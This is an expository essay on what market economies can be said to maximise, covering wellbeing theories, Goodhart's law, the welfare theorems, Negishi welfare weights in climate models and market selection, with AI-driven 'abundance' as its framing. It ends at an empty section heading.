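# What Economic Systems Optimise For, and Whether Abundance Is a Meaningful Objective

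## What it means for an economy to optimise something

An economic system is the set of arrangements through which a society decides what to produce, how to produce it and who gets it. People often describe such systems as maximising something. Some economists say markets maximise welfare, some critics say they maximise profit, and governments try to raise gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces. Each description attributes an objective to the economy, meaning a quantity the system tends to increase, or a ranking of outcomes it tends to move up, whether or not anyone chose it.

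The history of the drug eflornithine shows how far two standards can diverge. It treats the late stage of sleeping sickness, a parasitic disease that tsetse flies spread in equatorial Africa and that kills everyone who goes untreated. According to the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), production stopped in 1999 because the drug earned no profit. That left doctors with melarsoprol, an arsenic derivative that burns the veins and kills about one patient in twenty. In autumn 2000, according to The Philippine Star's *Drugs return as trypanosomiasis reemerges* (2003), the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb won clearance in the United States to sell eflornithine as a cream for women's facial hair. The cream sold at $54 a tube, but companies still would not make the drug for sleeping sickness.

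The market had worked when judged by what buyers would pay, since an ingredient moved from a use that lost money to one that made money and customers got something they valued, but it had failed when judged by lives. The case does not count entirely against markets, though. After the publicity, the manufacturers agreed to donate 60,000 vials a year for three years, and Cathy Hewison, an MSF doctor in Sudan, remarked that her hospital had the drug only because someone had found a cosmetic use for it.

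People who build AI now name abundance (loosely, plenty of what people want or need) as the goal, which makes it pressing to ask what economic systems optimise for and whether abundance would be a meaningful objective to give them. Elon Musk, speaking alongside President Trump at the White House in September 2026, called an "age of abundance" by far the most likely result of advanced AI, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'*. In January, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had promised "massively more abundance", provided that policy does not go badly wrong, according to Dagens' *Sam Altman says AI will make money worth more as prices collapse*.

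### Three senses of "optimise"

The word covers three claims, and evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for another.

An equilibrium claim is about the result of trading. Buyers look for the best value and sellers for the best price, and trading may settle at a point that looks as if somebody had maximised a total, although nobody tried to. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) summarises the textbook version, in which profit draws resources to where they add most to welfare, and total consumption in the resulting equilibrium tracks total welfare. This holds only under the theory's conditions. The paper also points out that equilibrium models tacitly assume an unchanging world, so they can miss failures that markets have not yet had time to correct.

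A selection claim is about a process in which firms that cover their costs stay open and firms that do not eventually close. The survivors come to look like skilled profit-makers, even if their managers followed habit or got lucky. The process works even if nobody understands it, and John and colleagues apply the same account to peahens choosing mates. Economists rely on selection when they treat the existence of a business practice, such as fixed wages, as a sign that it is efficient. That inference needs care, because survival shows only that a practice was good enough at whatever the market rewarded, compared with the rivals that happened to exist.

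A policy claim is about a target that someone sets and pursues. A government with a growth target and a bank with a sales quota both optimise in this sense. One can ask who chose the target and whether they chose well, whereas anyone involved in an outcome that came about through equilibrium or selection may not have chosen it.

All three senses apply to eflornithine, a drug for sleeping sickness. In 1999 the market was in an equilibrium where nobody offered a price that made the drug worth producing. A company that kept making it would have had to cover the loss from other products, and selection works against companies that do this when competition is hard enough. The drug became available to patients again through policy, because MSF and the World Health Organization set treatment as a target and pressed the manufacturers to meet it.

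### Three accounts of wellbeing

Anyone who says an economy pushes toward the wrong thing needs a standard to judge it by. The usual standard is wellbeing, meaning how well a life goes for the person living it. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) opens by distinguishing wealth, which is valuable only as a means, from wellbeing, which is what ultimately makes a life go well. Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three families, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sets out the main objections to each.

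Under hedonism, wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Robert Nozick objected by imagining a machine that gives people any experiences they like, such as writing a great novel, without their knowing that the experiences are unreal. If pleasure were all that mattered, plugging in for life would be wise, but many people think it would be a mistake. Hedonists can answer that the intuition against the machine is a useful habit of thought but weak evidence about value, and the argument remains unresolved.

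Desire theories equate wellbeing with getting what one wants. Derek Parfit objects by imagining a free, always available drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning and causes severe suffering in anyone who skips a dose. An addict would satisfy a strong desire every day for life, yet it is hard to see any reason to start taking the drug. Some desire theorists respond by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole, or by counting only the desires a person would have if fully informed.

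According to objective list theories, some goods, such as knowledge and friendship, benefit people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Critics call this elitist. A defender can reply that a theory about what is good for people does not by itself justify imposing it on them.

The choice of theory hardly matters for eflornithine, since saving a life is more important than removing hair on all three. The theories give different answers about products that people want but that harm them. *The Capitalist Alignment Problem*, an essay on the blog grecowansley, discusses OxyContin, an opioid painkiller that Purdue Pharma marketed by playing down the risk of addiction. Over the following two decades, hundreds of thousands of Americans died of opioid overdoses. The essay argues that doctors, pharmacies and consultants all had an incentive to supply something consumers would pay for, and that paying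 for something is not the same as flourishing. A reader commented that the market had done its job all too well and that the fault lay in the consumers' desires. The reader has a point about how the market supplied the drug, but Purdue had misled people about the risk, so even a desire theorist can object to the outcome if only informed desires count.

### Utility, willingness to pay and efficiency

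Economists mostly adopted the desire account because pleasure and pain are hard to measure and even harder to compare between people, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, while choices can be observed. So they inferred preferences from choices and represented those preferences with numbers.

The scale of a person's utilities is arbitrary. If Ana prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, utilities of 3, 2 and 1 describe her ranking, and so do 30, 20 and 10. As Neth notes in *Against Proxy Optimization*, decision theory normally treats a utility function *u* as interchangeable with any *v = au + b* in which *a* is positive. Multiplying Ana's utilities by ten therefore leaves her preferences unchanged, but it multiplies her influence tenfold in a sum of everybody's utilities. Anyone who wants to add utilities across people must first decide how much to count each person's, using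 multipliers that economists call welfare weights.

Diminishing marginal utility means that each further unit of a good adds less utility than the one before. On a cold night, a second blanket helps less than the first. The same is plausibly true of money. If utility rises with the logarithm of income, a common assumption, an extra $1,000 adds nearly ten times as much utility at an income of $10,000 as at $100,000. Applying that ratio to two people, rather than to one person at two points in life, again requires deciding how to compare their utility.

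Willingness to pay is the most money a person would give up for something, and it depends on how much money the person has. Suppose a farmer with sleeping sickness would give everything he owns, worth $40, for a cure, and a customer in New York would pay $54 for a tube of cream. A ranking by willingness to pay puts the cream above the cure.

There is still a good case for letting willingness to pay guide production. grecowansley describes Soviet cars of the 1980s that had no windscreen wipers, because thieves took the blades and owners could hardly find replacements. The factories knew how to make wipers, but the planners lacked the information and the incentive to have enough spares made. In a market, when bad weather breaks more blades, the price rises and manufacturers produce more, without anybody estimating the national need. grecowansley ends the essay by preferring a market that is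 somewhat misaligned with human values to a planner who cannot do the necessary calculations.

An outcome is Pareto efficient if no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. If one of two people has all the bread and would be worse off with any less, the division is Pareto efficient even if the other person starves. An externality is an effect of a transaction on other people that its price doesn't reflect, such as the smoke that a factory's neighbours breathe. Governments can correct for it with a tax that matches the harm, which economists call a Pigouvian tax.

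In the case of eflornithine, the patients' poverty mattered more than externalities, the usual explanation when a market does damage. Treating one patient does protect the neighbours a little, since flies carry the parasite from person to person, but a market with every external cost correctly priced could still have stopped making the drug. The stoppage could also have been Pareto efficient, because that standard takes the distribution of purchasing power as given, and resuming production would have made somebody worse off.

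### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what people really want, as test scores stand in for education. John and colleagues give three reasons why complex systems can rarely do without proxies: people cannot observe most large goals directly, they cannot foresee every consequence of an action, and they need to rank options on a single scale to choose consistently among many of them. But a proxy tends to lose its link to the goal once people use it as a target, a problem known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart.

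Some proxies are incomplete from the start. A step counter leaves out sleep and diet even if its owner never tries to raise the count. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. A coach who does this will pass over some better players who are shorter, even though nobody has cheated. Here the coach can limit the damage by treating height as only partly informative and considering other things too.

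Other proxies fail because people aim at them, which changes how well the proxy tracks the goal. In 1902 French officials in Hanoi, who wanted fewer rats, paid a reward for each dead rat and later one cent for each tail. Before the bounty, a dead rat had been a reasonable sign of progress. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but then rats without tails began to appear in the streets, perhaps because catchers had released them to breed, and some people set up rat farms. When the officials ended the programme, the farmers released their now worthless rats and the rat population surged.

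John and colleagues explain the mechanism by distinguishing actions that serve only the goal, actions that raise only the proxy, and actions that do both. Officials reward the proxy to encourage actions that do both, but the reward also encourages actions that raise only the proxy, which often take fewer resources. The bank Wells Fargo, for example, rewarded its staff so heavily for selling extra accounts that some opened accounts without the customers' knowledge.

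Maximising an incomplete proxy can do harm even without fraud, because resources are finite. Neth shows this with a small model. Suppose people care equally about happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*, so total value is *x + y*, and resources limit them to combinations where 2^*x* + 2^*y* is at most 20. The best they can do is *x = y* ≈ 3.32, for a total of about 6.64. If they can measure only happiness and maximise that, *x* rises to about 4.25 and *y* drops to zero, for a total of about 4.25. That is a loss for people who started with 3 of each, a total of 6, but a slight gain for people who started with 2 of each, a total of 4.

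The harm a proxy does therefore depends on the starting point and on how far the neglected good can fall. If a rule in the same model keeps beauty at 3 or above, maximising happiness alone gives a total of about 6.58, close to the best possible. Safety standards and pollution limits can work this way, letting firms pursue profit while setting a minimum for something profit leaves out.

Goodhart's law is a tendency with exceptions. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form, in which pushing a measure too far becomes useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it becomes harmful. The paper proves that the outcome depends on the gap between measure and goal, especially on how likely that gap is to be extremely large. A follow-up, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), adds a benign form, in which pushing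 the measure does not harm the goal.

Markets also have their own way of correcting bad targets. In a story that is probably invented, a Soviet factory made millions of flimsy nails when planners rewarded the number of nails, and a single enormous nail when they rewarded the weight. A private firm that did this would run out of customers. John and colleagues argue that market selection limits proxy failure inside firms because a company whose internal targets stray too far from what makes it competitive loses profits and may go bankrupt. But profit is itself a proxy, and they list it beside GDP as a stand-in for prosperity and wellbeing. Competition gives a firm a reason to keep its internal targets in line with profit, but profit may still diverge from wellbeing. The most developed argument that something keeps the two aligned comes from equilibrium theory.

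## Equilibrium theory: what an ideal market maximises

General equilibrium theory studies all of an economy's markets together. In a competitive equilibrium, each consumer buys the best basket of goods they can afford, each firm picks the production plan that earns the most profit, and the supply of each good equals demand at the prevailing prices. Everyone takes prices as given, because nobody is big enough to move them. The two welfare theorems connect this equilibrium to Pareto efficiency. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu published the modern versions in 1951.

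### The welfare theorems

According to the first welfare theorem, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. Suppose another way of sharing out the goods would make Ana better off and nobody worse off. At the equilibrium prices, Ana's new basket must cost more than she has, or she would have bought it already. Everybody else's new basket must cost at least as much as they have, because anyone who could get an equally good basket for less could have used the leftover money to improve on it. So the new baskets together cost more than everybody's total wealth. That is impossible, because total wealth is the value of the goods there are to share. Production doesn't change the argument, since firms have already chosen the most valuable output at those prices.

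The proof works only if people always have some use for more money, know what they are buying, and care only about their own consumption, and if everything they care about has a price that no single trader can influence. It assumes nothing about who owns what, so the theorem also holds in an economy where one family owns nearly everything.

The second welfare theorem is the converse, that any Pareto-efficient outcome can arise as a competitive equilibrium if someone first redistributes wealth in the right way. As Goeree (2024) notes in *The Economy's Potential*, this result depends on convexity, which the first theorem does not need. Convexity means, roughly, that people like mixtures of goods at least as much as extremes and that production has no economies of scale. Medicines often violate the second condition. If a drug costs $1 billion to develop and $1 a dose to make, efficiency requires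 that everyone willing to pay $1 gets a dose, but a company that charged $1 would never recover the cost of development.

Many economists take the second theorem as a reason to leave production to markets and have governments deal with inequality through taxes and transfers. But the theorem requires transfers that people cannot affect by changing their behaviour. Real taxes depend on income or spending, so they alter how much people work and buy, and redistribution usually reduces output.

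### Negishi's weights

An economy has many Pareto-efficient outcomes, and the first welfare theorem does not identify the one the market reaches, the competitive equilibrium. Takashi Negishi's *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* (1960) showed that this outcome maximises a weighted sum of everybody's utilities. Each person's weight is the inverse of their marginal utility of income, which is the extra utility they would get from one more dollar.

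The derivation begins with a single consumer. For each good, *p* is the price and *u* is the extra utility she gets from one more unit, while *m* is her marginal utility of income. If she has chosen the best basket she can afford, the last dollar she spends on each good gives her the same extra utility, since otherwise she could gain by moving a dollar from one good to another. So *u/p = m*, or *u = m × p*, for every good she buys.

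A planner with the same goods to distribute could maximise a weighted sum of utilities, in which each person's utility has a weight *a*. At the planner's best distribution, shifting a little rice from one person to another cannot raise the total, so one person's weighted loss must equal the other's weighted gain. If *u* is the utility a person gains from a little more of a good, per unit, then *a × u* is the same for everybody who gets some of that good.

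The last step is to check whether the market's distribution passes the planner's test. In the market *u = m × p*, so *a × u = a × m × p*. The price is the same for everyone, but *m* differs from person to person. If the planner sets each person's weight at *a = 1/m*, *a* and *m* cancel, and *a × u* equals *p* for everyone. No small change can then improve the market's distribution by the planner's standard. Negishi assumes that utility is concave, meaning that equal additions to a basket never bring increasing gains in utility. Under that assumption, a distribution that no small change can improve is the best overall.

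Negishi used the result to prove that an equilibrium exists. He started with an arbitrary set of weights and the prices that go with the planner's best distribution under those weights. At those prices, some people's baskets cost more than their income and other people's cost less. Negishi defined a rule that raises the weight of anyone who is underspending relative to the weight of anyone who is overspending. He used a fixed-point theorem to show that at least one set of weights needs no adjustment. With those weights, everybody's spending matches their income, so the planner's distribution is also a market equilibrium.

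*The Market's Social Welfare Function* (DeLong, 2003) reaches the same weights by working out which sum the market maximises. It also points out that every efficient outcome maximises some weighted sum, so showing that such a sum exists adds little to the first welfare theorem. Negishi's result is informative because it identifies the weights.

These weights depend on how each person's utility is written. Multiplying Ana's utilities by ten, for example, cuts her weight to a tenth. Whether the utility functions are concave also depends on this choice. In an example from *Yquilibrium* (2023), one person's utility is *x√y* and the other's is *y√x*. If they have one unit of each good to share, giving everything to one of them yields a total utility of 1, whereas the equilibrium when they are equally rich yields about 0.77. Maximising the unweighted sum would therefore leave one person with nothing.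 Taking the logarithm of each utility preserves both people's rankings and makes the functions concave, so Negishi's method then works.

### A worked example

Clara has $900 and Dan has $100 to spend on 100 kilograms of rice. Each person's utility is the natural logarithm of the kilograms they get. The rice sells out at $10 a kilogram, with Clara buying 90 kilograms and Dan buying 10.

With logarithmic utility, the marginal utility of income is one divided by wealth, so it is 1/900 for Clara and 1/100 for Dan. The weights are the inverses, 900 and 100, or 9 to 1. A planner with these weights would maximise 9 ln *x* + ln(100 − *x*), where *x* is Clara's rice in kilograms, which is highest at *x* = 90. Moving one kilogram from Clara to Dan at that point would lower her utility by about 1/90 and raise his by about 1/10. His gain is about nine times her loss, and the weights of 9 and 1 cancel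 that difference. With equal weights, the planner would give each of them 50 kilograms.

The previous example can't show the gains from trade because it has only one good. Goeree gives another with two goods, in which the first person cares twice as much about good X as about good Y and the second person has the opposite tastes. Suppose there are three units of each good and the first person starts with 90% of both. In equilibrium, she has about 95% of X and 82% of Y, while the second person has given up some X for more of the Y he prefers. Both gain, but if they have comparable logarithmic utilities, the poorer person gains about 0.55 units of utility and the richer one less than 0.01. The welfare weights are still 9 to 1 in favour of the richer person. A market can thus give most of the gains from trade to a poor person and still reach a distribution that only a planner who favoured the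 rich would choose.

The weights matter most when one person's gain excludes another's. Suppose a single dose of medicine is on sale, and it would add 0.2 units to Clara's utility and 1 unit to Dan's, on top of the logarithm of whatever money they have left. Clara would pay up to about $163 for it. Dan would pay up to about $63, and however much he needed it, he could not bid more than the $100 he has. Clara gets the dose although Dan would benefit five times as much. The outcome is Pareto efficient, because Dan cannot offer her enough to give it up. Her weighted gain is also larger than his, since 9 × 0.2 is more than 1 × 1.

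If they had started with $500 each, Clara would have bid about $91 and Dan about $316, and Dan would have got the dose. The second welfare theorem is appealing in practice because, once wealth is equal, Dan's bid reflects how ill he is, so nobody else needs to know.

### One dollar, one vote

In *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, Argenziano and Gilboa (2016) describe the market's weights as "one dollar one vote". They imagine two professors who both want the only reserved parking spot beside their department. Frank uses a wheelchair and Ted can walk. Most people think Frank should have the spot, but Ted might buy it if he is much richer.

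The claim that Frank needs the spot more is a comparison between two people's utilities, which economics textbooks often call meaningless. Argenziano and Gilboa try to give such comparisons an empirical basis in the limits of perception. People notice a change in a weight only if it is large enough relative to the original weight, a regularity known as Weber's law. The smallest change someone can reliably detect is called a just-noticeable difference. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed counting all such differences equally, whoever perceives them. By that measure Frank would probably get the spot, because three steps on the way to the building make a large difference to him, while Ted may not even notice them.

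They support Edgeworth's proposal with a theorem. Suppose that when a change affects only one person, society prefers it exactly when that person notices an improvement. Society's ranking must then essentially be a weighted sum of utilities that counts each just-noticeable difference equally. Weber's law also leads to logarithmic utility. If people are equally sensitive to money they save for the future, the weights that correspond to the market outcome are proportional to those savings, much as Clara's and Dan's weights are proportional to their wealth.

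Argenziano and Gilboa discuss a flaw in their measure. A wine expert can tell apart two bottles that taste the same to a beginner, so the rule gives the better bottle to the expert, who probably gained that expertise by drinking a lot of good wine. People who have been wealthy can learn to notice finer differences, and the rule then adds to their advantage. The measure is more convincing for a wheelchair user's journey to work than for luxury goods.

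They criticise competitive equilibrium for taking the initial inequality as given, not for creating it. Voluntary trade starts from what people already own and makes improvements that all parties accept.

A related theorem, described in *Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare* (Garg, Tao and Végh, 2024), avoids some of the trouble with utility scales. Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale proved it in 1959, and Eisenberg extended it two years later. It applies to a market with a fixed supply of goods and buyers with fixed budgets, and assumes that doubling everything in a person's basket doubles their utility. Under these conditions the equilibrium maximises the product of everyone's utilities, each raised to the power of that person's budget. If Clara and Dan's utility is the amount of rice they get, the market maximises *x*⁹ × (100 − *x*), where *x* is Clara's rice in kilograms,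 and she again receives 90 kilograms.

Multiplying Dan's utility by ten would multiply the whole product by a constant, so the same allocation would still maximise it and the arbitrary choice of units doesn't matter. The weights are the budgets, so they are known from the start, whereas Negishi's weights are generally known only once the equilibrium is. The product is zero if anyone gets nothing, which gives the poor some protection, though it is weak when budgets are 9 to 1.

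The doubling assumption is restrictive because it implies that rich and poor people with the same tastes spend the same share of their budgets on food. For other concave utilities, Garg and colleagues prove that every equilibrium still reaches at least 69% of the largest possible weighted geometric mean of utilities, which is the product rescaled to the units of one person's utility. They also show that the same market can have several equilibria, and that a person can fare much better in one than in another. In such a market, starting wealth does not determine which outcome it reaches or which weighted sum it maximises.

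### The dispute over climate models

Negishi's weights have had practical consequences in climate policy. Economists estimate how fast the world should cut emissions using integrated assessment models, which combine models of the economy and the climate. Many of these models divide the world into regions and maximise the regions' total welfare. If a dollar adds more welfare in a poor region than in a rich one, the calculated optimum includes huge transfers from rich regions to poor ones. Modellers who wanted advice about carbon, not world poverty, therefore gave richer regions higher weights, chosen so that an extra dollar counted equally everywhere.

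In *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*, Stanton (2010) objects that these models treat welfare as more valuable in rich regions, and that most people who rely on the results don't know this. She also finds it inconsistent that the models give future generations' dollars less weight because they assume those generations will be richer, which weakens the case for cutting emissions now, but do not apply the same reasoning to rich and poor people living at the same time. She would accept several remedies, including publishing results with and without the weights, or openly adding up money and no longer calling it welfare.

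One group of modellers that Stanton quotes worried that without Negishi weights, climate change "would be drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment". Lang (2025), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, lists other reasons for using them. The weights make it convenient to calculate a competitive equilibrium, exclude transfers that governments would be unlikely to make, and lead to the same carbon price everywhere, which cuts emissions at the lowest monetary cost. Anagnostopoulos, Carceles-Poveda and Tauman (2018), in *Value Preserving Welfare Weights for Social Optimization Problems*, offer a more principled justification, though it depends on accepting three axioms about how a bundle of goods contributes to welfare. They derive weights from these axioms and show that in standard competitive economies they coincide with Negishi's.

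Stanton concedes that the weighted results would be optimal if redistribution between regions were impossible. DeLong argues in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* (2016) that this concedes too much, because even then a good policy would give equal weight to its effects on each person's utility. Suppose that no one can transfer money between Clara and Dan, but a government can adopt a rule that costs Clara $10 and saves Dan $5. With logarithmic utility, Clara loses about 0.011 units and Dan gains about 0.05, so equal weights favour the rule. Negishi's weights multiply these effects by 900 and 100, giving a loss of 10 and a gain of 5, so the rule fails. For small changes, using Negishi's weights amounts to adding up gains and losses in dollars.

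Lang tests how much the difference matters using RICE, a well-known climate model by William Nordhaus. He excludes transfers between regions but gives everyone's welfare equal weight. The best uniform carbon price for 2025 is then about 15% higher than with Negishi weights. If rich regions can have higher carbon prices than poor ones, total emissions over the whole period are 21% lower. The uniform price is higher mainly because of Africa, which has the largest additional damage from warming and the fastest population growth in the model. The best carbon price for Africa is therefore more than twice as high as the best price for the United States.

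Lang proves that equal weights raise the uniform carbon price only if poorer countries prefer a higher price than richer ones do. They might prefer a lower one if warming did them comparatively little damage, or if a higher price led them to cut emissions much more than richer countries and so bear more of the cost. His simulations nonetheless support DeLong's argument, since a modeller can exclude transfers without giving rich people's welfare more weight. Negishi weights remain a sensible choice for simulating what competitive markets would do, but using them to recommend a policy requires a separate ethical argument.

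### Where the conditions fail

The welfare theorems and Negishi's result both apply to markets that meet demanding conditions. DeLong's short list of these conditions is no externalities, no increasing returns to scale, adequate information about goods and no market power. When a market fails to meet them, its outcome is usually inefficient, meaning some change would benefit everyone. That change would raise any sum that gives everybody positive weight, so the market's outcome does not maximise any such sum.

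The first welfare theorem fails when there are externalities, because people then care about more than their own baskets. If a dye works earns $5 on each tonne and ruins $8 worth of fish downstream, both sides would gain from a deal in which the fishers pay $6 a tonne to stop production. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people will strike such deals if bargaining is easy and rights are clear. Two neighbours may well manage it, but millions of people who breathe the same air can hardly negotiate with every driver, and each would prefer that others pay.

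A firm with market power raises its price by selling less. It turns away some customers who would have paid more than the cost of serving them, so it forgoes trades that could have benefited both sides. Competition normally limits this, but where average costs keep falling as output grows, as with a water network, the largest firm can undercut any rival.

The full version of the theory assumes that no markets are missing, so people can trade every good for delivery at every date and in every circumstance, such as an umbrella next March if it rains. In reality, no one can insure against being born to poor parents, and people who will live in the next century cannot bid for a stable climate today. Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that when some markets are missing or information is imperfect, equilibrium is generally inefficient, even compared with what a government could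 achieve under the same limitations. An actual government might still not find the right intervention.

Poor information can destroy a market, as George Akerlof showed in 1970 with the example of used cars. Suppose that cars are worth anything from $0 to $2,000 to their owners, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to buyers. Every car should be sold, since a buyer values it more than its owner does, but buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $1,000. At any lower price the same thing happens with worse cars, and no trade takes place. Warranties and independent inspections are among the responses that markets themselves have produced.

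Fixing some of these failures while others remain can make matters worse. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed this in 1956, in a result called the theory of the second best. If one condition for efficiency fails and nobody can restore it, meeting the other conditions is in general no longer desirable.

Suppose a single firm sells a chemical and can sell *Q* tonnes at a price of $100 − *Q* each. Each tonne costs $20 to make and does $40 of damage to other people. The firm maximises its profit by selling 40 tonnes at $60. This happens to be the best quantity, because the full cost of a tonne, including the damage, is also $60. The net gain, meaning the most buyers would have paid minus production costs and damage, is $800. If a regulator breaks up the firm but leaves the pollution alone, competition pushes the price down to $20 and sales up to 80 tonnes, and the net gain falls to zero.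 If the regulator instead leaves the monopoly alone and imposes a pollution tax of $40 per tonne, sales fall to 20 tonnes and the net gain falls to $600. If the regulator makes both reforms, the net gain returns to $800.

This weakens the common argument that a more competitive economy must be closer to the ideal. It also weakens the case for intervening whenever an economist can point to a market failure, because the intervention interacts with every other distortion. In both cases, someone has to work out what the particular change would do.

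### Whether a market has an objective at all

Some of the market's best-known defenders would reject the question of what it maximises. Friedrich Hayek distinguished an organisation, such as a firm or an army, from a spontaneous order, which arises from many people's actions without anyone designing it. An organisation has aims and can be judged by how well it serves them. Hayek saw the market as a spontaneous order that lets people with different, even conflicting, aims benefit from each other's efforts, and he denied that it ranks those aims on a common scale. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) also implies that nobody could do Negishi's planning exercise in practice, because the facts a planner would need, such as what each factory can spare this week, are scattered among millions of people and affect prices only through their trades.

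In *What Should Economists Do?* (1964), James Buchanan urged economists to study exchange and stop treating the economy as one big problem of allocating resources. He later argued that a market's outcome does not exist as something to aim at until people have traded, because they work out what they want as they choose. On this view, Negishi's planner has no utility functions to maximise before people trade.

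Robert Sugden seeks to defend markets without relying on the claim that they satisfy preferences. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018) he judges an economic system by the opportunities it gives people to make deals that all parties to them want. He proves a counterpart to the first welfare theorem, in which a competitive equilibrium gives every group of people the opportunity to make any feasible deal among themselves that they would all choose. The result holds even if people's preferences are inconsistent or change over time. It shares one limitation with the original theorem, which is that opportunities in a market also depend on wealth, so the result can hold even though Dan could not afford the medicine.

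The same disagreement comes up when people compare markets to AI systems. Some describe pollution and similar harms as terms missing from the market's objective function, which a tax or subsidy could add. Critics reply that a market has no source code where anyone could edit an objective. They say it consists of people who trade for their own reasons, and it goes wrong when their separate choices leave all of them worse off than they could have been. The two sides can agree on a pollution tax, but the critics' description is more accurate. A tax changes prices, and the result depends on how everyone responds, which is why the chemical tax in the earlier example backfired.

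Negishi's theorem is consistent with all of this, because it describes where trading ends up, not what the traders want. Under ideal conditions, trading maximises the weighted sum even though Clara, Dan and the rice seller don't care about it, just as a hanging chain settles into the shape with the lowest potential energy without having any aim. The description is still useful because it explains why the dose went to Clara and correctly predicts that it would have gone to Dan if they had been equally rich.

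A market also differs from an agent that pursues a goal. Someone who wants to cure Dan will still want to after losing money, whereas the weights in Negishi's sum change whenever the distribution of wealth does. A large inheritance or a new tax therefore changes what the market can be said to maximise, even if nobody has chosen a new objective. A society that dislikes the market's weights can change them by changing who owns what.

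Hayek thought markets could be judged even though they have no common purpose. In the second volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1976), he suggested preferring the society in which we would choose to place our children if we knew that chance would decide their position in it. He used this test to defend the market and did not intend it as a sum of utilities. Still, a parent whose child might be either Clara or Dan has no reason to count Clara's welfare nine times as much as Dan's.

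## Competition at work: what firms and platforms are selected to do

Negishi's theorem describes an ideal market once trading has settled. In real markets, firms open and close while prices are still moving, and their managers rarely know enough to maximise profit. Economists who still treat firms as profit-maximisers often appeal to selection, in which firms that lose money eventually close, whatever their managers intended.

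### Survival without intention

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, gave the classic version of this argument. Managers cannot foresee the results of their decisions, so aiming to maximise profit does not settle whether they should choose a plan with a higher average return or one with a narrower range of possible losses. Competition then selects firms by their results, whether those came from skill, imitation or luck.

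Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road has the stations can predict where the traffic will be, although no traveller had a plan. If the stations move to another road, the traffic will appear there instead, without any driver changing route.

A surviving firm's profit may be far below the most it could have made, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone jogs. Long survival also doesn't prove that a firm is well run. Alchian uses an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off to toss coins and each pair plays until both players have won the same number of tosses. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. Someone who saw only those pairs might attribute the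 leading players' success to skill, even though it was due to luck.

Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that natural selection helps to justify assuming that firms maximise profit. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) reviews later attempts to prove this. Friedman's conclusion holds in a model by Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, where prices are fixed, every firm has access to the same technology and firms grow by reinvesting their earnings. The most profitable firms grow fastest and come to dominate. But when prices respond to what firms do, the ranking of firms by profitability can keep changing, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

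A further problem, which Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner identified in 1999, is that maximising expected profit is not the best way for a firm to survive bad luck. A firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends will not let its cash reserves grow beyond a certain level, because its owners would rather have the money. A long enough run of losses will then bankrupt it. A firm that keeps more cash pays its owners less but tends to last longer.

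### Who ends up with the wealth

Economists have proved more precise results about investors in complete markets, meaning that no markets are missing. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, showed that if traders are equally patient and some have accurate beliefs, only those with accurate beliefs keep any wealth in the long run. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to a wide class of such economies.

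A betting game shows how it happens. Eva and Felix start equally rich and bet on repeated tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Eva knows this, but Felix thinks the coin is fair. Both have logarithmic utility, so each splits their stake according to the odds they believe. Eva puts 60% on heads, and Felix puts 50%. Each winning bet earns a share of the pot in proportion to its size. Each head therefore multiplies Eva's wealth relative to Felix's by 1.2, and each tail multiplies it by 0.8. Eva is about 7.5 times as rich as Felix after 100 tosses with 60 heads, and more than 20,000 times as rich after 500 tosses with 300 heads.

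A patient bettor can end up richer than a more accurate one. If Eva spends 4% of her wealth after each toss and Felix spends 1%, she loses about 3% per toss relative to him, while her better forecasts gain her only about 2%. Felix therefore ends up with nearly all the wealth, even though he is still wrong about the coin.

Who keeps the money does not depend on how much good it does them. As Felix loses his money, his weight in Negishi's sum also shrinks.

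Felix accepted every bet, and the outcome is Pareto efficient given what each of them believed. Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) argue in *A Case for Incomplete Markets* that Pareto efficiency is a poor standard when people trade only because they disagree about the facts. In one of their examples, two people with logarithmic utility disagree about which of two outcomes is more likely, and each gives their own pick a 60% chance. They trade until each will consume 0.6 units if their pick occurs and 0.4 if it doesn't. Both expect to gain, but if the outcomes are equally likely, a guaranteed 0.5 would give both higher utility on average.

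Blume and colleagues also prove that among equally patient people, an outcome that is efficient by the true odds never lets anyone's consumption dwindle to nothing the way Felix's does. They conclude that borrowing limits or transaction costs can sometimes improve welfare. Because a regulator does not know the true odds either, Blume and colleagues look for restrictions that would help across a wide range of possible odds.

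The selection results can fail when markets are incomplete. If some investors are irrationally optimistic about an asset, they may push its price so high that better-informed investors sensibly choose to spend more now and save less, which can leave the optimists with the wealth in the long run. Since many real markets are missing, the theorems give only weak support to the idea that rich investors must have been right.

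### When profit tracks benefit to customers

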